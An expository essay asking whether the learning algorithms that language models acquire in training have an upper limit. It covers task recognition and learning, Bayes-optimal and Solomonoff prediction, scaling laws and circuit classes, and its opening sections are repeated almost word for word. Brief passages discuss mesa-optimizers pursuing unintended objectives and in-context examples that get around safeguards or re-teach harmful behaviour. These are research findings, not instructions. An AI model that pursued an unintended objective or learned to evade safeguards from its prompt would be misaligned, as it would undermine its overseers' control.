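# Is there an upper limit to the learning algorithms that language models acquire in training?

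## What an implicit learning algorithm is, and what a limit on it would mean

A large language model is a neural network that its developers train to predict text. Given a stretch of writing, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Networks of this kind, once they are large enough, can also do something that nobody programmed into them, which is to pick up a task from a few examples. Suppose the model receives these four lines:

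```
Orders rose sharply in the second quarter. -> Positive
The company will close two of its plants. -> Negative
Profit was well above the forecast. -> Positive
The board cancelled this year's dividend. ->
```

A large model will usually continue with "Negative", even though the prompt (the text that the model receives) never states the task. Answering doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Researchers call this in-context learning.

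Two learning processes produced that one word of output. The first is gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, which repeatedly measures the error in the network's predictions and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. It finished setting the weights before anyone wrote the prompt. The second happens while the model reads the prompt, when the fixed weights use the three solved examples to improve the fourth answer. An implicit learning algorithm is the procedure, stored in a trained model's weights, that the model uses to improve its predictions from what is in its context. No engineer wrote this procedure. The open question is how sophisticated it can become as models grow.

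Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made the phenomenon famous with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They typically put 10 to 100 solved examples in the prompt, as many as would fit, and the model answered without any weight updates. They called gradient descent the outer loop and learning from the prompt the inner loop. In a footnote, they left open whether the inner loop learns new tasks from scratch or recognizes patterns from training.

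The inner loop need not resemble the outer one. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of research on how neural networks combine known parts into new wholes, points out that the inner loop can have a different learning rate, a different way of updating and different built-in preferences among explanations. Its best example is an experiment by Lake and Baroni. Ordinary networks had done badly at inferring the rules of a small artificial language and applying them to new combinations of words. Lake and Baroni trained a network on many such puzzles, each with its own rules and a few sample sentences, and then froze the weights. The network was almost perfectly accurate on puzzles it had never seen. Gradient descent had produced a learner that was good at a kind of generalization that gradient descent itself was not particularly good at. We therefore can't infer a limit on the inner algorithm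 from the known weaknesses of the outer one.

### The machinery, briefly

Nearly all the models discussed here are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and the smallest model that Brown and colleagues trained alongside it has 12. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions in the text. Each position has a query and a key, and it receives information from the positions accessible to it whose keys match its query well. Training determines what the queries and keys respond to.

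A forward pass is one run through the whole stack of layers, ending in a prediction of the next token. To write a paragraph, the model runs one pass per token, each time taking in what it has written so far. This lets it use a chain of thought, writing out intermediate steps before its answer. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that a phrase as simple as "Let's think step by step" can be enough to prompt this.

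Training comes in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, about 300 billion tokens for GPT-3. Post-training is all the training after that, including reinforcement learning (training by reward), which shapes how the model behaves.

### Recognizing a task and learning one

The business news example is weaker evidence of learning than it looks. A model trained on much of the internet has already processed many examples of news sorted into good and bad, so it may use the three solved lines only to identify which of its existing skills to apply.

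Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave the two possibilities names. Task recognition means identifying a task already known from pre-training and applying what the model knows about it. Task learning means acquiring a mapping from inputs to labels that was not in the training data. They made the difference exact. Write $x_i$ for the example inputs and $y_i$ for their labels. If a model only recognizes tasks, then

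$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}),$$

which is to say that it makes no difference which label goes with which input. The model needs to see that the inputs are news items and that the labels are "Positive" and "Negative", and that is all.

Researchers can test this by scrambling the labels. A post by the Stanford AI Lab describes an experiment on 12 models, the largest of them GPT-3, in which random labels hurt accuracy only slightly, whereas an ordinary learning method would have failed. Pan and colleagues repeated the test on 16 classification datasets and added a converse test, which kept the pairing between inputs and labels but replaced the labels with meaningless numbers, letters or symbols. Even a GPT-3 variant with 350 million weights, given eight randomly labelled examples, scored about ten points above chance, so recognition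 doesn't require a large model. With the meaningless labels, small models improved little when given extra examples, while two of the largest, given 16 examples, did as well as they did with the real labels.

That looks like task learning, but Pan and colleagues allow that it could count as an advanced form of recognition. The model might be matching the pattern in the examples to a concept it already has, then noting that "1" now stands for "positive". The same doubt applies to an example in the Stanford AI Lab's post, where GPT-3 learned almost perfectly to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports. That task is unlikely to appear in the training data, but the categories and the operation of swapping labels are both familiar, so the model may only have had to combine them.

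I think recognition and learning differ, but where one becomes the other depends on how many familiar pieces a model can recombine. If it can recombine enough of them, recognizing one combination out of an astronomical number amounts to learning for most practical purposes. An upper limit would then depend on how many combinations the model can reach and how varied they are.

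## What an implicit learning algorithm is, and what a limit on it would mean

A large language model is a neural network that its developers train to predict text. Given a stretch of writing, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Networks of this kind, once they are large enough, can also do something that nobody programmed into them: they can pick up a task from a few examples. Suppose the model receives these four lines:

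```
Orders rose sharply in the second quarter. -> Positive
The company will close two of its plants. -> Negative
Profit was well above the forecast. -> Positive
The board cancelled this year's dividend. ->
```

A large model will usually continue with "Negative", even though the prompt (the text that the model receives) never states the task. Answering also does not change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Researchers call this in-context learning.

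Two learning processes produced that one word of output. The first was gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, which repeatedly measures the error in the network's predictions and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. It set the model's weights and finished before anyone wrote the prompt. The second happens while the model reads the prompt, when the model, with its weights now fixed, uses the three solved examples to improve its fourth answer. The procedure it uses is an implicit learning algorithm, meaning a procedure stored in a trained model's weights by which the model improves its predictions from what is in its context. No engineer wrote it, and nobody knows how sophisticated it can become as models grow.

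Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made the phenomenon famous with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They typically gave it 10 to 100 solved examples, as many as would fit in the prompt, and had it answer without updating its weights. They described training as an outer loop and learning from the prompt as an inner loop. In a footnote, they left open whether the inner loop learns new tasks from scratch or recognizes patterns from training.

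*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of research on how neural networks combine known parts into new wholes, points out that the inner loop can differ from the outer one in its learning rate, its way of updating and its built-in preferences among explanations. It cites an experiment by Lake and Baroni on a task where standard networks tend to fail, which is applying the rules of a small artificial language to new combinations of words. Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on many such puzzles, each with a few sample sentences from which a reader could infer the rules. The transformer was almost perfectly accurate on puzzles it had not seen in training. Gradient descent can therefore produce a learner that generalizes in ways that standard networks tend not to, so the known weaknesses of the outer algorithm don't establish a limit on the inner one.

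### The machinery, briefly

Most large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and the smallest model Brown and colleagues trained alongside it has 12. Within a layer, an operation called attention moves information between positions in the text. Each position has a query and a key, and it receives information from other positions whose keys match its query well. Training determines what the queries and keys respond to.

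A forward pass is one run through the whole stack of layers, ending in a prediction of the next token. To write a paragraph, the model runs one pass per token, each time taking the text so far as input. This lets it produce a chain of thought, in which it writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that a phrase as simple as "Let's think step by step" can be enough to prompt one.

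Training comes in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, about 300 billion tokens for GPT-3. Post-training is all the training after that, including reinforcement learning (training by reward), which shapes how the model behaves.

### Recognizing a task and learning one

The business news example is weaker evidence of learning than it looks. A model trained on much of the internet has already been trained on many examples of good and bad business news, and of people calling it good or bad. It may need the three solved lines only to select which of its existing skills to apply.

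Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated the two possibilities. Task recognition means identifying a task that the model already knows from pre-training and applying that knowledge. Task learning means acquiring a mapping from inputs to labels that was not in the training data. They also gave the difference a formal statement. Write $x_i$ for the example inputs and $y_i$ for their labels. If a model only recognizes tasks, then

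$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i, y_i\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}),$$

which means that it makes no difference which label goes with which input. The model needs to see that the inputs are news items and that the labels are "Positive" and "Negative", and that is all.

Scrambling the labels therefore tests whether a model is learning from the examples or only recognising the task. A Stanford AI Lab post describes an experiment on 12 models, the largest of them GPT-3, in which random labels barely hurt performance, though they would have made an ordinary learning method fail. Pan and colleagues ran the same test on 16 classification datasets and added a converse test, which kept the pairing intact but replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols. Even a GPT-3 variant with 350 million weights scored about ten points above chance when given eight randomly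 labelled examples, so recognition doesn't require a large model. With the arbitrary labels, small models improved little when given more examples, while two of the largest, given 16 examples, did as well as they did with the real labels.

That looks like task learning, but Pan and colleagues allow that it could be an advanced form of recognition, with the model matching the examples to a concept it already has and mapping "positive" to "1". The same may be true of a case in the Stanford AI Lab's post, where GPT-3 learned almost perfectly to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports. That task is unlikely to be in the training data, but the categories and the operation of swapping labels are familiar, so the model may only have had to combine them.

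The distinction between recognition and learning is real, but where it falls depends on how many familiar pieces a model can recombine. If it can recombine enough of them, recognizing one combination out of an enormous number amounts to learning for most practical purposes. Any upper limit then depends on how many combinations the model can reach and how varied they are.

### Four meanings of "sophisticated"

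The sophistication of these algorithms could mean any of four things: how close the model comes to the best possible predictor, how wide a range of tasks it can learn, how long a computation it can carry out, or whether it can build new concepts on ones it has just learned. Closeness to the best predictor has a ceiling on any fixed distribution of tasks, but the other three need not have one.

Coin flips give a simple example of an upper limit on learning. Suppose that each training sequence is a run of flips from a different coin, and that every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After $n$ flips with $h$ heads, the best estimate of the chance of heads is $(h+1)/(n+2)$, which is one half before any flips and two thirds after three heads in four flips. This rule is a learning algorithm because its estimate improves with more data, and no other algorithm does better on average over such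 coins.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, set out the general case. Let $\tau$ stand for a task, $P(\tau)$ for how often it comes up, and $P(x \mid \tau)$ for the probability that it generates the sequence $x$. Averaging over the tasks gives

$$\xi(x) = \int P(x \mid \tau)\,P(\tau)\,d\tau .$$

Now score a predictor $\pi$ by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to what actually came. Its expected loss exceeds that of $\xi$ by

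$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[-\log \pi(x)] - \mathbb{E}_\xi[-\log \xi(x)] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi \,\|\, \pi) \ge 0 .$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence on the right measures how far two distributions differ, and is zero only when they are identical. So $\xi$ is the Bayes-optimal predictor: no other predictor does better on average on tasks from that distribution. Genewein and colleagues add that a network reaches $\xi$ if it is expressive enough and training fully converges. They warn that limited data, imperfect optimization and unfamiliar inputs can all prevent a frontier model from reaching it. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) reports one such failure in small networks, where every model's performance degraded once sequences ran longer than those in training.

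The ceiling depends entirely on the tasks. For coins, the optimal predictor is a formula that fits on one line. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example at the other extreme, in which the tasks are all the programs that a universal computer can run, with shorter programs more likely. The optimal predictor for that distribution is Solomonoff's, which no computer can calculate exactly. Human text lies somewhere between these extremes, and nobody can write down its distribution, so knowing that a ceiling exists does not tell us how high it is.

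A model's breadth, the range of tasks it can learn from context, is also separate from its optimality, so a model can be at its ceiling and still be a narrow learner. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on coins of every bias, then tried to get them to predict well when the bias was either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal odds. No prompt could achieve this, but changing the weights did. A run of flips can move the model's estimate of the bias toward 0.2, 0.8 or a value in between, but it cannot make the model assign probability to only those two values.

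The range of tasks a learning algorithm can handle has no obvious limit, because one procedure can cover infinitely many. In linear regression, each task is a hidden list of coefficients that the model must infer from examples. A network that has memorized a thousand lists can only choose among them, while one that solves for the coefficients can handle any list. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, reserves "true" in-context learning for success on a list that was not among the training tasks.

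Serial depth is the number of steps in a computation that must happen one after another. GPT-3's 96 layers limit the serial depth of a single forward pass, and the limit is the same for easy and hard problems. A learning method that refines its guess through a thousand successive corrections will not fit in one pass unless some shortcut compresses them into fewer steps. But designers can add layers, and a model can write out its steps, so this kind of limit depends on the model and how it is used.

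Students can understand chapter five of a textbook because they can build on what they just learned in chapter four. *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023) gives modest evidence of this ability in GPT-3, which worked through several regression tasks in one prompt and did better on the last than on the first. It had apparently adjusted its expectations to the kind of task it was getting. But the tasks were all of one kind, so this is still far from learning a series of new concepts that each build on the last. The gains are also short-lived in most current systems because, as *What are the real problems of continual learning?* observes, what a user explains to a model in one conversation is gone in the next.

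### Learned optimizers

A year before GPT-3, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked an older form of this question in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They wanted to know under what circumstances a trained model will itself be an optimizer, which they define as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent fits this definition because it searches through network weights for ones that score well on the training objective. They call it the base optimizer, and if it produces a network that runs its own search with its own objective, they call that network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is Greek for "below"). The network's objective is a safety concern because the programmers never specify it. It is whatever happened to do well in training,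 and pursuing it in other settings may lead to something that nobody wanted.

On this definition, behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do so. An implicit learning algorithm likewise need not be a mesa-optimizer, since the coin formula learns as well as anything can by counting and dividing, without searching.

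Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) revisited the question in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* and left it open. They compare two accounts of in-context learning. In the first, the model uses a stock of pattern-matching heuristics tied closely to its training data. In the second, it has learned an optimization algorithm that it applies to the examples in its context. They call this "mesa-optimization", using the term more loosely than Hubinger and colleagues did. They find the pattern-matching account incomplete because it covers learning from demonstrations but explains little about learning from interactive feedback or about genuinely novel tasks. They find that the evidence for learned optimization is mostly confined to simple problems, where some researchers think attention layers carry out gradient descent and others think they carry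 out a faster method. Their list of research questions includes "Which learning algorithms can transformers implement in-context?"

### Which limit, and what would count as evidence for it

That sentence can be read in several ways, and much confusion comes from answering one reading with evidence for another. It could be about expressivity, which is what a network of a given size could compute with some setting of its weights. It could be about learnability, which is what gradient descent finds in practice from a given body of data. It could be about what text prediction rewards, since training creates no pressure to build an elaborate learner if a crude one predicts the text equally well. Or it could be about what researchers have observed in trained models.

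Petrov and colleagues, whose result Anwar and colleagues discuss, show that a relatively small transformer with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy, given the right prompt. This is a very strong expressivity result, but the weights are hand-crafted, the prompts are unrealistically long, and nobody knows whether training on ordinary text would produce such a network. Experiments on small models have a related weakness. In their survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023) report the objection that many such studies explicitly train a model to learn from examples, which is not how developers train language models.

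The four questions constrain one another, though mostly in one direction. If no setting of the weights can compute something, training cannot produce a model that does, but proving that such a setting exists does not show that training will find it. Observing a model succeed at a task shows that it has the ability, while a failure may come from an awkward prompt or from post-training that suppresses the ability.

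A language model can do more sequential computation by writing out its reasoning than it can in one forward pass, so a limit on a single pass doesn't necessarily apply to a model that can write. A 96-layer network that writes a thousand tokens of reasoning can perform up to 96,000 layers of computation in sequence, even if each token carries only a little information forward. Most claims about what transformers cannot do depend on whether the model is restricted to one forward pass or can write intermediate tokens.

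The other distinction is between a limit for each model size and a limit that no scaling removes. Every model has a limit of the first kind, because it has finitely many weights and layers. Write $S(N)$ for the sophistication, in any one of the four senses, of the best learner that training produces with $N$ weights. Each $S(N)$ may well be finite, but the question is whether they all stay below some fixed level however large $N$ becomes. Carlini's *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, an essay on how uncertain forecasts should be, illustrates the usual argument for such a level by comparing scaling to building taller and taller towers, which gets one closer to the moon, but only so close. Growth in $S(N)$ cannot by itself show whether language models have such a limit, because $S(N)$ could rise forever and still approach a bound.

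### What depends on the answer

If learning from context were already near a ceiling, larger models would mostly just have more knowledge, and tests on current models would be a fair guide to how future models will respond to a new prompt. If it keeps improving, a larger model may learn skills from its prompts that it did not show in any test before release. Anwar and colleagues warn that material in a prompt might enable dangerous new capabilities or get around safeguards. They add that if, for any behaviour, some prompt can make a model produce it, then preventing misuse by prompt may be impossible in principle.

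The abilities of the strongest current models are not clean evidence of what pre-training produces, because these models have all had heavy post-training, much of it reinforcement learning. A model that works out an unfamiliar problem over many pages may have learned the method from text prediction, from rewards for correct answers, or from both. Post-training can also weaken learning from context. Anwar and colleagues cite experiments by Wei and colleagues in which instruction tuning, a kind of post-training that teaches models to follow requests, made models less likely to let the examples in a prompt override what they had already learned about the labels.

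Post-training sometimes has a shallower effect. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) compares Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. Post-training had lowered the initial probability of harmful behaviour, but the model could still learn that behaviour from examples as readily as before. Paired comparisons like this one are the best way to separate the effects of pre-training and post-training, but they require access to the model from before post-training. Pan and colleagues took a similar precaution by using versions of GPT-3 without instruction tuning.

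## The argument from the training objective: how much predicting text demands

Pre-training rewards a model only for predicting the next token better. If human-level thinking were enough to predict human text perfectly, pre-training would stop rewarding better learning algorithms at about that level, and language models would have a clear limit. Many people have assumed a limit like this, reasoning that because humans wrote the internet, a network that learns to reproduce it can at best think as well as they do.

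In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since long before language models, published a short argument against this view. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes themselves:

```
8633, 89, 97
```

Someone can make a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors, by picking the primes and multiplying them. A model that reads the list from left to right sees 8633 before 89 and 97, so it has to factor 8633 to predict 89. If the primes came first, it would only have to multiply. Primes this small can be found by trying about two dozen divisors. If the primes have 300 digits, a laptop can still multiply them instantly, but nobody knows how an ordinary computer could factor the product in any reasonable time.

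Yudkowsky also gives more ordinary examples. To predict the text of a scientific paper, a model has to anticipate experimental results that the scientist only had to write down. A person may spend days writing an essay, but the model has a fixed number of layers in which to predict each token. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting a particular person's mistakes requires understanding that person well.

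The training objective therefore has no ceiling at human ability, but that doesn't mean any network will exceed it. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT models obviously won't factor large numbers this way. An analogy from the discussion of his post is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's next move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. A network trained to play it will probably win a third of the time, and we can't judge how clever that network is from the difficulty of perfect play.

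### Copying human steps or going beyond them

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also expected that a model would be much smarter than a human if it predicted text well enough. But he asked how models get their useful abilities before they predict text anywhere near that well. A model could forecast the outcome of a news story directly, or predict what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step. If the written reasoning gives better forecasts, part of the model's ability comes from copying steps that work for humans.

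This is a serious problem for using Yudkowsky's argument to make predictions about real models. The internet is full of proofs, tutorials and worked solutions, and the easiest way to predict the next line of a proof may be to learn the methods mathematicians use. A model that got its methods this way could be very capable and still have few that people had not already written down. Christiano thought that direct prediction was better in some ways and copied reasoning in others, and that the balance was an empirical question. Steven Byrnes has a related doubt about whether imitating someone who learns can amount to learning. Christiano's comparison isn't a clean test, because writing out steps also gives a model more forward passes, and the extra computation might improve its performance even if it had copied nothing.

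Another reply in the same discussion agreed that text prediction doesn't cap out at human intelligence, but disputed Yudkowsky's further claim that the task is harder than being a human. It argued that part of what human brains do is predict what the senses will deliver, and that doing this perfectly would be just as unlimited a task. For example, a physicist looking at data from a particle collider needs a model of subatomic particles to predict what will be on the screen. On this view, a language model differs from a brain in its data, its architecture and its limited resources. A predictor with limited resources should use them where they reduce error most, for example by modeling people's systematic mistakes and ignoring the random ones.

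Yudkowsky agreed that the two tasks, taken in the abstract, can't be ranked that way. He said he had only meant to rebut the claim that imitating humans prevents a model from surpassing them. I think his argument succeeds at that, and that the reply is right that any limit would come from the model's resources and from what training finds.

### The ideal predictor

With unlimited resources, the end point of better prediction is Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s for data that any program might have produced. It gives a program of $|p|$ bits the weight $2^{-|p|}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability it assigns to a sequence $x$ is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $x$:

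$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}.$$

Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol by discarding every program that disagrees with the data so far and averaging the predictions of the rest, with more weight on shorter programs. After 0101010101, the short program that repeats "01" outweighs the longer programs that continue differently.

This method learns remarkably fast. If a program of $K$ bits generates the data, then $M(x)$ can never fall below $2^{-K}$, so the total loss over the whole sequence is at most $K \ln 2$. For a 1,000-bit program that is 693 nats, however long the sequence runs. (A nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms. A model loses one nat when it gives the actual token a probability of about 37%.)

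Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* gives a short proof that no computable predictor can match Solomonoff's method. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, a second program can run it at every step and output the opposite of its prediction. The predictor is then wrong every time, even though the program that generates the sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor. Solomonoff's method learns every computable sequence, so it cannot be a program. Small transformers can learn to approximate it on simple data, but every approximation fails on some sequences.

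Legg also proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence with a generating program of up to $n$ bits must itself take roughly $n$ bits to describe. This limits what any individual model can learn. GPT-3's 175 billion weights, at 16 bits each, come to 2.8 trillion bits, so no model of that size can learn every sequence whose shortest program is much longer than that. But the limit rises with the number of weights, so it is no obstacle to scaling. It is also far too loose to be informative, because Legg allows the predictor unlimited time and data. And it applies only to learning *every* sequence up to some complexity. A very simple predictor can learn some sequences far more complex than itself. For example, a rule for spotting repetition can learn a long random string that keeps repeating.

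### Why the reward shrinks

Predicting human text is much less demanding than predicting every computable sequence, and some of the text is unpredictable. Even the best possible predictor would have an average loss equal to the entropy of the text. In 1951, Claude Shannon estimated this entropy at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character by having people guess upcoming letters.

Researchers summarize progress toward this floor with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the losses of many trained models. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, write the best-known one, the Chinchilla law of 2022, as

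$$L(N, D) = E + A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. The constant $E$ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large $N$ and $D$ become. The other two terms are the reducible loss. They shrink slowly. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, halving the part that depends on model size would take 1,024 times as many weights.

Researchers extrapolate $E$ from the models they have trained, so there may still be something to learn when a model's loss reaches $E$. What looks random depends on the observer's computing power. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make this precise with pseudorandom generators, programs whose output no observer with realistic computing power can tell from chance without the secret key. Yudkowsky's list of primes is a similar case. A model that cannot factor loses about 684 nats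 on each 300-digit prime it has to predict, and a fitted scaling law will include that loss in $E$ even though the preceding digits fully determine the prime.

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer Gwern published after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, describes what a model learns as its loss falls. Guessing at random gives a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5, and learning to spell brings it to between 3 and 4. Later skills are harder to learn and lower the loss by less. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", instead of guessing, lowers it by less than 0.02 bits per character, and keeping track of whether someone in a story is dead lowers it by far less than that.

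Optimists and sceptics can both use this observation. If the last improvements require reasoning, a model that achieves them must reason. But if they reduce the loss so little, training may never reach them. Gwern concedes that reaching them might require more text than exists, or that a model might use its capacity to absorb more facts instead.

### Whether training can pick up a rare skill

Consider a skill that helps on one token in a million and saves 2 nats each time, which is like raising the probability of the right token from 10% to 74%. Learning it lowers the average loss by

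$$2 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.000002 \text{ nats}.$$

The new skill would lower the loss too little to be visible on a loss curve. For comparison, Xu and colleagues tested a change to the training method that lowered their smallest model's loss by about 0.006 nats, 3,000 times as much.

Gradient descent can still find this skill, because it adjusts the weights in response to errors in each batch of text rather than by comparing average losses. A badly predicted token affects the weights about as much whether the skill it calls for is common or rare. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens would include 300,000 occasions for this skill, or about three in each update of 3.2 million tokens. But millions of other tokens affect the same weights in the same update, which makes the skill harder to learn.

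Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offered an influential account of how this competition plays out. They proposed that a network's knowledge comes in discrete chunks, called quanta, which it learns in order from the most to the least frequently useful. Suppose that each token calls for exactly one skill and that the $k$-th most common skill has frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. Let the loss on a token be $b$ before the model has the relevant skill and $a$ afterwards. Once the model has learned the first $n$ skills, its only excess loss comes from the tail it hasn't reached. If each skill takes up $c$ weights on average, a model with $N$ weights learns about $N/c$ of them, and its loss is

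$$L(N) \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)} \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{-\alpha},$$

where $\zeta$, the Riemann zeta function, makes the frequencies sum to one. This is the form that *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a paper on language model architecture, derives. It has the shape of the scaling laws that researchers observe.

Under this formula, loss can be a misleading measure of ability. With $\alpha = 0.1$, doubling the number of weights doubles the number of skills but reduces the excess loss by only 7%. The list of skills has no end, so a model family could keep acquiring abilities forever while its loss levelled off. A skill needed on one token in a million would rank about 33,000th by frequency of use, and a model of GPT-3's size would reach it if each skill took up fewer than about 5 million weights. *Olmo Hybrid* shows that, under the same assumptions, a network with a more expressive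 architecture has a lower loss at every size.

This argument assumes that text contains an endless supply of ever rarer skills. Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted scaling on toy datasets. For real language models, they sorted behaviours into skills by comparing how training on different tokens would change the model's weights, and found only tentative evidence that the skills' frequencies roughly follow the predicted power law.

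More recent work mostly keeps the idea of skills but disputes how models acquire them. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel, so a network could start learning a rare skill before it had finished learning all the more common ones. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the quantization model with a "domino" model, in which learning one skill allows the network to start learning the next. In the quantization model, the number of training steps needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency. In the domino model, each further skill takes about as long as the one before, so rare skills would be learned much sooner than in the quantization model. The paper doesn't claim that the domino model fully describes scaling.

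A further problem is that the parts of a sophisticated learning algorithm may be useless until they all work together. In that case, no individual weight change would improve prediction, and gradient descent would have no gradient to follow. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) gives some reason to think this problem is less severe. Its networks performed poorly for a long stretch of training before suddenly mastering the task, but they had been gradually building internal features that the solution needed. This evidence is limited because the tasks were small and algorithmic, and nothing else competed for the network's capacity.

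The parts of a rarely needed procedure may also be useful on their own in ordinary text. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticizes the quantization model for treating skills as independent when some build on others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence from partly trained language models that they learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. It also cites evidence that splitting the loss by type of example reveals breakthroughs that the average hides. A model could therefore learn a procedure it rarely needs if each part helps with something common.

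General learning algorithms have another advantage over narrow skills: they improve prediction a little in many places. Suppose a thousand different patterns each occur on one token in a million. A model could learn them one by one, or it could learn a procedure that works out any of them from context and is useful on one token in a thousand. Gwern makes a similar point about arithmetic. A network can memorize many sums more easily than it can learn to add, but no table will cover all the sums on the internet, so eventually addition is the easier solution. This advantage is the best reason to expect text prediction to produce real learning algorithms. It is a weaker reason to expect ever better ones, since training rewards each improvement only for what the previous algorithm missed.

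### Whether finite text sets a bound

People have written a finite amount of text, and Xu and colleagues note that the computing power used for training is growing faster than the supply of text. Developers can train a model on the same text several times, but repetition adds no new examples of a rare pattern, and a large network can memorize the examples it has already seen.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of limited text by training models with 72 million to 1.4 billion weights on 100 to 400 million distinct tokens. The Chinchilla law implies that a shortage of text should raise the loss by the same amount at every model size. In their experiments, it raised the loss more for larger models. If that holds at full scale, adding weights without adding text would help less and less. But how much a model can learn from a given text also depends on the training method. For a model with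 257 million weights, a much stronger penalty on large weights lowered the loss on unseen text from 3.88 to 3.42. These datasets are thousands of times smaller than those used for large models, so the exact figures may not apply at that scale.

Solomonoff's weighting gives a rough idea of how complex an algorithm a given amount of text can justify. A procedure that takes $k$ bits to describe is worth having only if it saves more than $k \ln 2$ nats over the whole text. The one-in-a-million skill would save 600,000 nats over GPT-3's training data, which justifies a program of about 108 kilobytes, enough for a fairly elaborate learning algorithm. A skill needed on one token in a trillion would probably not come up in that data at all. Finite text therefore limits even an ideal learner, but the limit is high and rises with the amount of text, and gradient descent may well fall short of it.

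Finzi and colleagues argue that a learner with limited computing power can get more structure out of text than its writers put in. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited computing power could simulate the rules exactly and would need to know nothing else. An observer with less power does better by learning about the objects that emerge, such as the "gliders" that travel across the grid, and so ends up with concepts that appear nowhere in the rules. They caution that the extra structure won't necessarily be useful for any particular new task.

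The same reasoning applies to text that computers generate. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, given only the rules and no human games. Developers can likewise generate unlimited text, such as lists of factored numbers, that a model predicts better if it learns a chosen kind of computation. They can't generate facts about the world this way, but acquiring a learning algorithm may depend more on varied problems than on facts.

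## Proofs about what a transformer can compute

Training can produce a learning algorithm only if some setting of the network's weights computes it, however much the algorithm would lower the loss. Theorists investigate which computations transformers can perform by comparing transformers with circuits, a model of computation that computer scientists have studied for decades.

### Circuits and the class TC0

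A circuit is a network of gates that passes bits in one direction, from its inputs to an output. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if any of them is, and a NOT gate flips its input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates on the same level can run at the same time, but each level depends on the results of the one before, so depth measures how many steps must happen in sequence.

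Each circuit takes inputs of one length, so solving a problem for every length requires a family of circuits, one for each length $n$. AC0 is the class of problems that such a family can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates if the circuits' depth stays constant as $n$ grows and their size grows no faster than some power of $n$. TC0 also allows majority gates, which makes it strictly larger, because no AC0 family can compute a majority vote. Majority gates also let a circuit count and add up long lists of numbers in constant depth. Theorists usually require the family to be uniform, which means that a simple program can write out the circuit for any $n$. Without this condition, a family could solve some uncomputable problems by having the answer for each length wired into the circuit for that length.

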